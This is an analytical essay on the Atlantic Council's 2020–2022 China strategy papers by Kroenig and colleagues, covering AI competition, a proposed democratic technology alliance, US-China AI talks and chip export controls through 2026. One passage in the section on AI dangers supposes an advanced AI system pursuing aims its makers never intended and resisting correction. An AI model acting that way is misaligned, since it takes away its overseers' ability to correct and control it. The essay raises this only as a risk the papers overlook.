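# Matthew Kroenig on AI and technology competition in the Atlantic Council's China strategy

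## The papers and their account of a technology race

Matthew Kroenig is a political scientist at Georgetown University who works on nuclear strategy and great-power rivalry. In 2020 he was also deputy director of the Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He had earlier worked in the strategy office of the US Secretary of Defense and at the Central Intelligence Agency. His coauthor Jeffrey Cimmino, a former breaking-news reporter, was a program assistant at the Scowcroft Center. Their paper *Global Strategy 2021*, published in December 2020, laid out a plan for the United States and friendly countries to compete with China. The plan covers several technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), computer chips, quantum computing and 5G wireless networks, and they expect leadership in these technologies to shape the rivalry as a whole.

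Ten experts contributed to the paper, one each from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They belonged to a working group linked to the D-10 Strategy Forum, a dialogue among leading democracies for which the Atlantic Council acts as secretariat. The ten supported the paper's general thrust and main elements but did not necessarily agree with every part. No government endorsed it, and neither did the officials who take part in the forum, so the "allied strategy" of the subtitle is a proposal to allies.

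Kroenig and Cimmino address what they call likeminded allies and partners, meaning the United States, other leading democracies and friendly states that they expect to act together. They want these states to defend and adapt the rules-based system, the institutions, alliances and norms that developed after 1945 under US leadership. The long-term goal is a stable relationship with a China that cooperates within a revised version of that system. They concede that this may take a generation or more, because they do not expect it from Xi Jinping and the leaders around him. In the short term, they want to stop China from undermining the system and to make confrontation damaging enough to China that its leaders reconsider. They deny that this amounts to regime change, since they would be satisfied with a more cooperative leadership even if it still governed in the Communist Party's name.

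Kroenig and Cimmino divide the strategy into three parts, which they call strengthen, defend and engage. Strengthening means investing in research, education and infrastructure at home and building new institutions abroad, including a D-10 technology alliance. Defending means keeping China out of sectors vital to national security, answering unfair trade with tariffs and deterring military attack. Engaging means keeping channels to Beijing open and cooperating on matters such as public health, climate and nuclear proliferation. They want governments to pursue all three at once. Technology is part of each, even engagement, where they suggest talks with China on the responsible use of AI and joint work on its medical applications.

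### The argument

Kroenig and Cimmino write that the West has led the world in technology for centuries, and that this lead helped make it rich and militarily strong. Technological and geopolitical leadership, they write, have "often gone hand in hand." They argue that AI, 5G, quantum computing, green technology and semiconductors could drive both prosperity and military supremacy in the near future, so whichever country leads in them will have a great advantage.

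The leader would also gain influence over standards. These include technical specifications, such as those that let phones from different makers use one network, and rules about use, such as when the police may scan faces in a crowd. Kroenig and Cimmino ask whether democracies will set standards that fit liberal values or China will set standards that suit an autocracy. Cimmino and Kroenig (2020) give the premise behind this worry in *Assumptions of the strategy*, a chapter that the Atlantic Council also issued separately. They hold that power and ideology both matter in the rivalry, and that a liberal democratic China would be unlikely to threaten its neighbors or flout trade rules as the present one does. By this reasoning, Americans should try to prevent a Chinese lead in AI but need not fear a Japanese or German one, as they would if power alone mattered.

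Kroenig and Cimmino consider the matter urgent because China is catching up. Its leaders set out to dominate the most important technologies under a program once called Made in China 2025, and a follow-up, China Standards 2035, is a plan for setting global technology standards. They attribute much of China's progress to methods they consider illegitimate: industrial espionage, subsidies for favored companies, and pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology in exchange for access to the Chinese market.

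Yet they do not think China has the better system for inventing things. They argue that openness encourages entrepreneurs and original thinking, and point out that the first two industrial revolutions took root in Britain and that the United States led the third. They say an autocracy can pour money into a chosen goal but has few people who can stop a bad decision, such as the one-child policy. They therefore recommend that democracies spend more on research without copying China's state planning.

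The claim that China is catching up and the claim that open societies innovate better are in tension. Theft and subsidy can explain how a follower closes a gap, since it can copy what already exists, but they cannot easily explain how it takes the lead, as Kroenig and Cimmino believe China already has in some fields. They attribute those leads to China's huge population, weak privacy protections and loose safety rules. These are advantages of size and autocracy, so they count against the idea that openness wins. A weaker version of the idea may still hold, in which open societies make more of the discoveries while a large autocracy is quicker to put some of them to use. Kroenig and Cimmino come close to this view when they remark that the United States is excellent at groundbreaking inventions but not always as good at producing them at scale.

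The history also doesn't show which way the causation runs. A rich and powerful country can afford more research, so geopolitical leadership may produce technological leadership as well as the reverse. Kroenig and Cimmino cite no source for the "hand in hand" claim, and the note at the start of their discussion of democratic strengths cites Kroenig's own book, *The Return of Great Power Rivalry*. They also don't explain how large a lead must be, or how long it must last, to bring the rewards.

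### The state of the race in 2020

Kroenig and Cimmino judged the contest field by field, and their verdicts were mixed.

| Field | Who led in 2020, in their judgment | Reasons and details they give |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | China | Large quantities of personal data for training AI, and few privacy protections |
| Driverless cars | Neither | The United States has better chips; China can scale up faster and tolerates more accidents |
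| Semiconductors | United States, especially in design | Production usually takes place abroad |
| Quantum technology | United States in computers; China perhaps in satellite communications | Much faster data processing, and encryption of unmatched strength |
| 5G networks | China's Huawei is a leader in the world market | Thirteen countries that they name had banned or restricted Huawei |
| Hypersonic missiles | China, in number of tests and speed of deployment | The missiles fly at five times the speed of sound and can maneuver |

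The evidence for two of these entries is weaker than it looks. Kroenig and Cimmino discuss quantum computers and quantum satellites together as "quantum computing," but the computers process information while the satellites help to send it securely, so a Chinese lead in satellites is not evidence of strength in computers. On hypersonic missiles, they cite a newspaper article by James Acton headlined "China's Ballyhooed New Hypersonic Missile Isn't Exactly a Game-Changer," which is much more measured than their own text.

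Kroenig and Cimmino give little evidence for their claims about AI. They cite no source for their claim that China leads in facial recognition. They call the two countries "neck and neck" in driverless cars, but the only note in that passage cites one *Wall Street Journal* article from April 2020. Elsewhere they describe China as a leader in military AI, citing a Congressional Research Service report called "Nonstrategic Nuclear Weapons," an unlikely source for a ranking of AI. The claims may have been right, but a reader cannot learn from the paper how far ahead China was, or by what measure.

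Even solid evidence on facial recognition would not have shown that China led in AI generally. A facial recognition system learns one task from pictures of faces, and a state that freely photographs its citizens can supply many of them. The general-purpose language models that came to dominate AI after 2020 learn from text and computer code, and training them takes enormous computing power. Street camera footage is of little use for this. Kroenig and Cimmino noticed the American lead in chips, the strength that would matter most for such models, but when they compared the two countries in AI, they counted it only as an advantage in driverless cars.

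Kyle Chan made the same distinction in written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. He wrote that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if the competition depended only on compute and the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. But according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, constraints on the industry and the government's priorities have driven Chinese developers to pursue other kinds of progress as well.

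The Atlantic Council's next paper on the subject, Engelke and Weinstein's *Global Strategy 2023* (2023), distinguishes more carefully between being first to a breakthrough and being best at turning technology into products. The first quantum computer able to break codes would give its owner a temporary strategic and military advantage, while making the best electric cars would bring an economic edge and only indirectly military strength. In Engelke and Weinstein's view, the United States led in both respects until recently, and China is now its greatest single challenger, perhaps already ahead in the practical knowledge that comes from a vast manufacturing base. They recommend promoting innovation, protecting valuable know-how and coordinating policy with allies, but list overreach among the main risks, since cutting ties for geopolitical reasons can damage economic interests. They also describe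 a possible 2033 in which China has pulled ahead and the major powers have failed to agree on basic norms for the riskiest research. Kroenig was editor-in-chief of the series, but the argument is Engelke and Weinstein's.

### The gap in 2026

By late 2026, researchers could roughly measure the gap between Chinese and American AI models. They usually compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which are available only through the developer's own service. Because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed models are American, the lag between the two groups is a proxy for the lag between the countries.

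Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight and closed models on one scale of general ability and identified when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2 from the American company Anthropic, had 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models, so China led the United States by about three months among open models.

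Part of the 93-day lag depends on when it is measured. The lag was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, and it will keep growing by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Release-day figures show the lag at its smallest, but they can be compared with one another. For the Chinese models that Raschka lists, they fall from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The series is short, and a different choice of models might show a less steady decline.

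Other measurements show a wider gap. The research group Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. On cybersecurity alone, Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. All these figures exclude unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

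Lags of this size are consistent with Kroenig and Cimmino's account of a narrowing gap, though the two gave no 2020 figure to measure the change against. The lags conflict with the view that China is ahead in AI as a whole, and they make it harder to leave open how large a lead has to be. The argument starts from a Western lead that lasted centuries, while the American lead in released models is now three to seven months. Whether that is enough to bring wealth, military strength and control over standards depends on things the scores do not measure, such as how quickly companies and armies adopt the models.

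### The dangers of AI

Kroenig and Cimmino see risks in AI as well as benefits. They warn that automation could put millions of people out of work and unsettle Western economies, and that fully autonomous weapons could select and attack targets without a human decision. They give the most space to surveillance, writing that Chinese companies have supplied facial recognition and other monitoring tools to authoritarian governments in Venezuela and elsewhere. To address these risks, they propose new international norms for responsible use.

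The papers do not discuss losing control of advanced AI, the possibility that a capable system might pursue aims its makers never intended and resist correction. This omission affects their argument. People use AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a democracy in the lead could plausibly restrain these harms, so they give further reason to want democracies in front. But loss of control could begin in a laboratory in any country, and rushing to stay ahead might make it more likely. Anyone who took this risk seriously would have to explain when the leader should slow down.

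The Atlantic Council has since published on catastrophic risk from AI. *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) appeared in September, before a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, and linked AI's place at the top of their agenda to concern about catastrophic risks to humanity. *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race* (2026), published the same day, called for the threat from the most advanced AI to be at the top of the agenda. Neither is evidence of what Kroenig thinks. A brief search found no general statement on AI by him from 2024 to 2026, and so no sign that his view had changed.

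## Developing technology together and agreeing rules for AI

Kroenig and Cimmino's plan for the technology race starts with domestic policy. Above all, they want each government to raise research spending. They also want governments to use their purchasing power, since armed forces buy a great deal of technology and can give a new product its first large order. Governments would pay companies, possibly through a new public bank, to build expensive plants such as chip factories and to bring production back from abroad. For AI, they also suggest that governments release data they hold, a cheaper measure that would let more researchers train AI systems.

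Kroenig and Cimmino also want more scientists and engineers. They say universities should become more affordable and governments should issue more visas to foreign students and technology experts, perhaps with no cap for people with advanced degrees. Elsewhere in the strategy, they ask for stricter visa screening to catch industrial spies. The two requests conflict over Chinese graduates, who are numerous in American science departments and the most likely to attract suspicion, and Kroenig and Cimmino don't say which should take priority. American policy later moved against the first request when President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee in September 2025 on new petitions for the H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers.

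### Subsidies and industrial policy

Kroenig and Cimmino reject state-led industrial policy. They argue that democracies already have a proven way of innovating and would damage it by taking on the problems of a planned economy. But paying companies to build chip factories is industrial policy by most definitions, because a government picks an industry, decides the market will build too little of it at home, and spends public money to change that.

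The position is consistent if their objection is to compulsion. They contrast their proposals with China's civil-military fusion, a policy of making private companies serve the state's technological and military aims, and say that Western governments should not force companies to cooperate. A firm that turns down an American grant loses only the grant. But this distinction doesn't justify their complaint about Chinese subsidies, which they list among Beijing's unfair practices. A subsidized factory in Arizona can undercut its competitors just as one in Shanghai can. They could reply that American subsidies only counter Chinese ones, or insure against losing foreign supplies in a war, but Chinese officials can defend their own subsidies in the same way.

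Kroenig returned to the subject with Ash Jain, an Atlantic Council colleague who had contributed to the 2020 paper. In *Toward a Democratic Technology Alliance*, Jain and Kroenig (2022) support subsidies, which they openly call industrial policy, but warn that governments may end up trying to pick winners. Congress was then debating more than $50 billion for American chip manufacturing, which it approved that July in the CHIPS and Science Act. Three years later the Trump administration converted grants to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10 percent. The stake grew out of the kind of subsidy Kroenig and Cimmino had proposed, but part-ownership is closer to the state-led model than anything in their proposals.

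### The D-10 technology alliance

The main international proposal is the D-10, a new group that would enlarge the G7 (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) to include Australia and South Korea, with the European Union as the tenth member and India as a possible addition. The D-10 would set common strategy on security, governance and the economy. A D-10 technology alliance, an idea Kroenig and Cimmino credit to the British government, would handle technology.

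Under the proposal, members of the alliance would do research together and pool data for AI. They would align their limits on Chinese investment and their export controls, which require companies to get a government's permission before selling sensitive technology abroad. They would agree on how to treat Huawei and would encourage other suppliers of 5G equipment, partly through Open RAN, a design that lets a phone network combine parts from different makers. They would also set norms for AI, surveillance, driverless cars and "smart cities."

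Kroenig and Cimmino expect the democracies' shared standards to become global because the democracies have large markets and regulators with wide reach. This is plausible for products. A Chinese carmaker that wants to sell driverless cars in Europe has to meet European safety rules, and may find it cheaper to build every car that way. It is much less plausible for surveillance, the use of AI that worries the two most. A police force in China or Venezuela that buys Chinese cameras needs nothing from the European market, so European rules give it no reason to change how it uses the cameras.

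### The argument from scale

Kroenig and Cimmino base the case for acting together on size. They write that China has "the advantage of scale against any of its competitors alone," but that a coordinated free world would dwarf this advantage. They give the United States 23 percent of world GDP and China just over 15 percent. Adding America's treaty allies brings the total to 59 percent, and adding the remaining democracies brings it to 75 percent. The coalition would therefore have nearly four times China's output, or nearly five times if every democracy joined. But the US economy alone is about one and a half times the size of China's, so by this measure China has no advantage of scale over the United States.

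Jain and Kroenig must therefore have some other measure in mind. China's economy is the world's largest after adjustment for its lower prices, but they set this figure aside because, they say, leading scholars consider unadjusted GDP a better guide to power. Research spending doesn't fit either, since they report that the United States spent $100 billion more on research and development than China did in 2020.

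Population is the most likely measure of scale, since Kroenig and Cimmino count it among China's advantages in AI. In 2020 China had about 1.4 billion people and the United States about 330 million, and China does outscale every rival except India by this measure. But the proposed alliance is then too small, because the D-10 countries and the whole of the European Union together had about 1.1 billion people. Adding India would bring the total to about 2.5 billion, well ahead of China, but India is the one member whose place Kroenig and Cimmino leave open. Their argument looks stronger than it is because they measure China's advantage by population and the allies' response by money.

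The plan to pool data depends on this reasoning. Jain and Kroenig repeat other analysts' description of China as the "Saudi Arabia of data," though they add that AI also depends on how developers process the data. They want a common data pool for AI development and a new body to keep it secure. They cite the EU's Data Governance Act, which provides for shared European data in fields such as finance and the environment, as a first step. A pool of medical scans or weather records could help researchers in those fields, but it would be less useful for general-purpose language models. Neither paper proposes that the allies share the computing power needed to train such models.

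Jain and Kroenig expect the democracies' combined research spending to remain far larger than China's, and see coordination as the remaining task. They suggest that members commit to spending a minimum share of GDP on research and pay into a fund for the most promising work anywhere in the free world. This could prevent wasteful duplication. But Kroenig himself credits much of the innovation in open societies to entrepreneurs and original thinkers, who often succeed by ignoring an agreed plan. The leading American AI models also come from rival companies, whose research an alliance of governments doesn't own and so cannot pool.

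### Two designs for an alliance

The 2020 paper devotes one paragraph to the technology alliance. Jain and Kroenig turn it into an organization and rename it the Democratic Technology Alliance. Senior officials would draft a charter, and leaders would announce the alliance at a G7 summit attended by Australia and South Korea. Each member would open an office for technology cooperation, and ministers would meet at least annually. The D-10 members would have permanent seats. Others, including India, Israel, the Netherlands, Sweden and Finland, would join on particular issues, and the alliance could work with companies and even non-democracies where useful. Moving India out of the permanent membership makes the alliance easier to run, but the permanent members would need India to outnumber China.

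The report also proposes that the democracies agree on rules among themselves before approaching China and Russia. Jain and Kroenig consider and reject the reverse order, in which Washington and Beijing would settle terms and then invite everyone else to accept them. They argue that the two governments may be too far apart to agree on anything meaningful, and that the United States would bargain from a stronger position with its allies behind it.

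They mostly ask questions about AI itself. Should a weapon choose its own human targets, and could its designers ensure that it obeys the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm? Might a machine one day decide to order a nuclear attack? How can democracies use facial recognition in airports without copying Chinese surveillance? They leave these questions unanswered and recommend that the alliance coordinate existing work, such as NATO's 2021 AI strategy and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They say that engineered viruses require binding regulations, but they propose none for AI, even for its use with nuclear weapons.

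Jain and Kroenig respond to several objections to the alliance. Some critics say it would divide the world into blocs, and they reply that the world is already divided. Others say that rules made without China will not work. Jain and Kroenig answer that the rules would still govern the members and might discourage misuse elsewhere. Critics also say that small groups working on one technology at a time would get more done. Jain and Kroenig concede that this may sometimes be true, but say the alliance would coordinate such groups and fill the gaps between them. That role is much smaller than the one the rest of the report gives the alliance, and it leaves open why governments would accept a coordinator above groups that already work.

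Rasser, Arcesati and colleagues (2020) published a competing plan, *Common Code*, two months before the 2020 paper. They wrote it for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, together with researchers from German and Japanese institutes. They chose members for their capabilities as well as their politics, and settled on the D-10 plus the Netherlands, with the EU as a nonvoting member. By the group's figure, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States make 90 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, so an alliance that wants to control this equipment needs the Dutch from the start. Jain and Kroenig leave them in the outer circle.

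After informal conversations with Indian officials in March 2020, Rasser and colleagues concluded that India would not want to be a founding member, and they proposed delaying its entry until the alliance had proved itself. The alliance would have no treaty and only a small secretariat. Each country would have one vote, and decisions would need consensus, which would protect small members but let any member block an export control that hurts its companies.

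The two plans differ most in what comes first. *Common Code*, by Rasser and colleagues, starts with supply chains, chipmaking equipment, digital infrastructure and standards, and leaves joint research and data for later. Kroenig's two papers begin with research and data. The order in *Common Code* is more practical, because three or four governments can jointly withhold a machine that nobody else makes, whereas pooling data requires a dozen countries to reconcile their privacy laws. Its argument that different allies hold different pieces of the technology, and none holds them all, is also better than an argument from size.

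### What governments built instead

No D-10 technology alliance exists. Jain and Kroenig noted in 2022 that Britain had put off its reported plan to expand the G7. Governments had instead set up several bodies that Jain and Kroenig considered valuable but too limited in membership and subject matter.

The most ambitious effort was the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, founded in 2021. Its members agreed on a joint roadmap for trustworthy AI and on a system for warning each other of chip shortages. Ministers met for the sixth time in April 2024 but did not meet in 2025, after Trump returned to office. The Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the G7, partnered with the OECD in July 2024. The Quad, which links the United States, Japan, India and Australia, has a working group on emerging technology and in 2021 announced a study of weak points in the chip supply chain.

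In December 2025 the Trump administration launched a newer grouping, Pax Silica, to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centers. The early participants included Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. The two Gulf monarchies would have no place in the core of a democratic alliance, but they have money and energy for data centers. Pax Silica is closer to *Common Code*'s idea of choosing partners for what they can contribute, but it does not require them to be democracies. It therefore does little for the other half of Kroenig's project, which was to make AI rules reflect liberal values.

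The allies failed their first test of unity on China in December 2020, the month the strategy appeared. On December 30, the EU and China announced that they had agreed in principle on an investment accord that promised European companies better access to the Chinese market. Jake Sullivan, the incoming US national security adviser, had publicly asked for early consultations with Europe about China, but European leaders went ahead without waiting for the new administration. Kroenig and Cimmino had warned that Beijing likes to deal with the democracies one at a time.

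The accord stalled for reasons that partly support them. In March 2021 the EU, the United States, Britain and Canada together imposed sanctions over China's treatment of the Uyghurs. China retaliated against members of the European Parliament, among others, and in May the Parliament froze its consideration of the deal. So the allies acted together within a few months without any new institution, and China's reaction stalled the accord.

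The dispute over privacy has moved more slowly. Kroenig and Cimmino acknowledge that American and European data standards differ greatly and that this will make common technology standards harder to reach. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement companies used to send Europeans' personal data to the United States. The two sides announced a replacement in March 2022, and from this Jain and Kroenig infer that allies can share data even when their laws differ. The European Commission approved the replacement in 2023, and it has lasted so far, with a lower EU court upholding it in September 2025. But it lets a company move its own customers' data across the Atlantic under certain protections, and handing such data to a common pool for training AI would be a much larger step.

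The two sides also disagree about regulating large technology companies. Jain and Kroenig report American concern that the EU's Digital Markets Act would mainly affect American firms and spare Chinese ones. When the Commission named the first six companies subject to the act in 2023, five were American, as feared, but the sixth was ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

### Talking to China about AI

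Kroenig and Cimmino also want the United States to talk to China about common standards for the responsible use of AI and the ethical limits of its military uses. They see room for joint work on diagnosing illness, finding treatments, monitoring the climate and saving energy. They expect the talks to be difficult and perhaps fruitless at first. As a rule, they want Washington to agree on a position with its allies and approach China as part of a bloc, and to avoid a "Group of Two" that leaves the allies out.

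Most of the talks so far have been between the US and Chinese governments alone. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a statement of principle with no means of checking compliance. But it addressed one of the questions Jain and Kroenig had left open, and they had thought the two governments might be too far apart to agree.

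A broader dialogue followed in 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng prepared it in New York in September, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also described the discussions as part of talks on trade and the economy. Trump and Xi then agreed at their summit to regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

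The American and Chinese governments described the agreement using different names for the technology. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still refers to an "AI Dialogue." On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent said the dialogue had begun.

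Kroenig and Cimmino recommended this kind of engagement but advised against the way it was arranged. Economic officials from two countries set it up, and the published terms give the allies no role. The terms also include no common standards, military limits or joint projects on health or climate, although "benefits" could later include such projects. These limited terms fit Jain and Kroenig's prediction that Washington and Beijing would struggle to agree on rules. But an incident channel can work without shared values or agreed rules, as long as someone in each capital answers when an AI system causes an emergency that the other side might mistake for an attack. Waiting for ten democracies to agree on a position first would only have delayed the channel.

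## Restricting China's access to AI technology

In 2020 Americans were debating whether to "decouple" from China, or cut economic ties with it. Supporters thought these ties endangered national security, while opponents thought cutting them would be catastrophically expensive and make conflict more likely. Kroenig and Cimmino recommend selective decoupling, "with a scalpel rather than a machete," and sort economic ties into four categories.

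The Atlantic Council's China strategy calls for the allies to stop dealing with China altogether in areas critical to national security, such as AI and 5G. Where China competes unfairly, as the strategy says it does in car parts, glass and paper, the allies should respond with tariffs or quotas. Countries that depend too heavily on China, such as South Korea, should find other suppliers and customers. All other trade, such as in Brazilian soybeans, Finnish construction equipment and cheap Chinese toys, can stay free as long as China opens its market in return.

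The categories overlap because security depends on the product, fairness on the seller's conduct, and dependence on the buyer's situation. Missile-guidance systems need rare-earth minerals, for example, so security concerns suggest that the allies should stop buying them from China. But China controls most of the supply, and the allies cannot stop until they have another source. Kroenig and Cimmino recommend new mines, processing plants and artificial substitutes. They praise Japan for cutting China's share of its rare-earth imports from 82 percent in 2010 to 58 percent in 2019, but after nine years of effort this rich and worried country still bought more than half from China.

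They also admit that because companies built existing supply chains for efficiency, rearranging them for security could slow innovation worldwide, but they don't estimate by how much.

### The instruments

Kroenig and Cimmino first propose requiring companies to disclose their owners, funding and ties to foreign governments before they enter sensitive sectors. They would ask companies and investment funds for five years of funding history, modeled on the five years of employment history that the United States requires from Chinese visa applicants.

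Washington later tried to act on this kind of information. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms in which they own at least a 50 percent stake. Within weeks the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule until November 9, 2026, as part of a trade truce in which China postponed new limits on rare-earth exports. American dependence on Chinese minerals had therefore limited how far Washington could restrict Chinese companies.

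Governments can screen foreign investments and block those that threaten national security. Kroenig and Cimmino want the US screening body, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, to block more Chinese investments. They also want the United States to help allies without screening procedures develop them. Britain's new screening law took effect in January 2022, and that November the government ordered the Chinese-owned company Nexperia to sell most of its stake in the country's largest chip factory. Since January 2025 the United States has also restricted American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology, which goes beyond what Kroenig and Cimmino proposed.

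Western firms would also need their governments' approval before transferring critical technology to Chinese companies, even through subsidiaries in China. The allies would put export controls on chipmaking equipment. These machines are a good target because withholding one denies China all the chips it would have made over years of use. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits with light of a very short wavelength, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. Chan dates the effort to keep them out of China to the first Trump administration, so on this point the strategy called for more of an existing policy.

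Finally, they propose an international technology-control regime to limit transfers to China. They don't say who would belong, what would happen when a member disagreed, or how the regime would fit with the D-10 technology alliance, which would also coordinate export controls.

### A chip designed for China

Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, has repeatedly made weaker versions for the Chinese market. The best known is the H20. American rules score a chip's processing performance by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs each second by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H20 performs about 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 2,368. Nvidia designed it to fall just below 2,400, the score at which some chips needed a license under the October 2023 rules.

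Kroenig and Cimmino name AI in their security category, as a field in which exchange should stop, but they don't offer a threshold for which chips to ban. Without one, the category seems to rule out Nvidia selling the H20, an AI chip, to China at any speed. But graphics cards for video games, laptops and phones can also run AI models. A ban on every processor that can do so would cover much of the electronics trade, so it would hardly be targeted.

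They also don't say what a threshold should measure. The H20 calculates far more slowly than Nvidia's H100, but it moves data in and out of memory faster, at about 4 terabytes a second compared with 3.35. Training a large model depends heavily on calculation speed, while running a finished one often depends more on memory speed. A limit on calculation speed alone can let through a chip that is poor for training but very good for running finished models.

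Kroenig and Cimmino's proposals also give officials conflicting guidance on civilian buyers. A hospital could use H20s to read scans, and an army could use the same chips to plan operations. Kroenig and Cimmino define the banned areas by whether the technology has military applications, so the hospital's intentions don't matter. But they also require government approval for technology transfers, which makes sense only if officials will sometimes give it. An official following the ban would refuse the sale, while one following the approval rule would ask who the buyer was.

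Their reasoning about dependence even partly supports selling the chip. They treat reliance on Chinese trade as a weakness that Beijing can exploit, so Chinese reliance on Nvidia should be useful to Washington. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended H20 sales in July 2025 on roughly this ground, saying he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. But every chip sold adds to China's computing power for years.

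Their proposal for joint AI work with China on health has the same problem, because researchers could hardly develop a diagnostic system together without exchanging AI technology. The Atlantic Council's *The US AI health data collision* (2026) lists American worries about transfers to China among the likely drivers of US policy on health data and health-related AI. Thibaut (2026) writes in *Balancing openness and control* that China also treats health data partly as a matter of national security. An exception for health research would have to specify which data and models could cross the border.

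### The controls from 2022 to 2026

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration began requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Eleven days later, Kroenig, Cimmino and colleagues (2022) updated the strategy in *An allied strategy for China after the 20th Party Congress*. The update never mentions AI by name. It mentions the new controls in one sentence, as a sign that Washington recognized the challenge, and does not discuss where the limits should be.

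Kroenig and colleagues still stood by the goals of 2020, but its wording changed in two places. They now told the allies to "strategically decouple from China, including by prohibiting Chinese engagement" in vital sectors. "Including" implies that the decoupling could go further, but they don't say how far. They also dropped public health from their list of subjects for cooperation, where joint work on medical AI would most naturally have fit.

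American policy on AI chips for China then changed several times.

| Date | US decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for chips that exceed limits on both processing performance and connection speed | Nvidia sells China versions with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Limits based on processing performance, whatever the connection speed | Nvidia designs the H20 |
| April 2025 | A license requirement for the H20 | Nvidia's H20 sales to China stop |
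| July and August 2025 | Licenses for the H20, with 15 percent of the revenue going to the US government | Chinese officials discourage companies from buying it |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the much stronger H200 | Nvidia can seek licenses for a chip it also sells at home |
| November 2026 | Licenses for data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies | Data centers must check who owns their customers |

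The January 2026 decision set the kind of threshold the 2020 strategy lacked. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory that moves less than 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times the score of the H20, whose sale the same administration had stopped nine months earlier. The exporter must show that American customers have enough chips, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Sales of any one chip to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States.

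This cap limits China's share but sets no fixed maximum. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia could ship that many under the cap only if it sold six million in the United States.

The January rule also treated Chinese companies more strictly abroad than at home. Officials would consider applications to export H200 chips to a company in China case by case, but would normally reject applications to supply its foreign subsidiaries. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that they had needed licenses to supply such subsidiaries since November 2023. Data centers that had received chips without a license could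 still use them for the time being, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centers abroad. Under the rule that took effect on November 19, exporters need a license to supply chips to data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Existing providers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or cut off access. Johnson reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that data centers must check their customers for direct and indirect Chinese ownership. Kroenig and Cimmino's disclosure rules would have made that ownership easier to find.

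The same rule requires licenses for AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because officials see a high risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Kroenig and Cimmino had named Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore among the partners that could help carry out their strategy.

### Evidence that the controls slowed China

China has much less computing power for AI than the United States. One of its largest AI data centers is Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI estimates in *Huawei Horinger* (2026) has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI put this at about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to about 141,000 H100-equivalents by early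 2028, but that its electricity use will double. Comparisons of single sites are weak evidence of national totals, since a country can spread its chips over many buildings.

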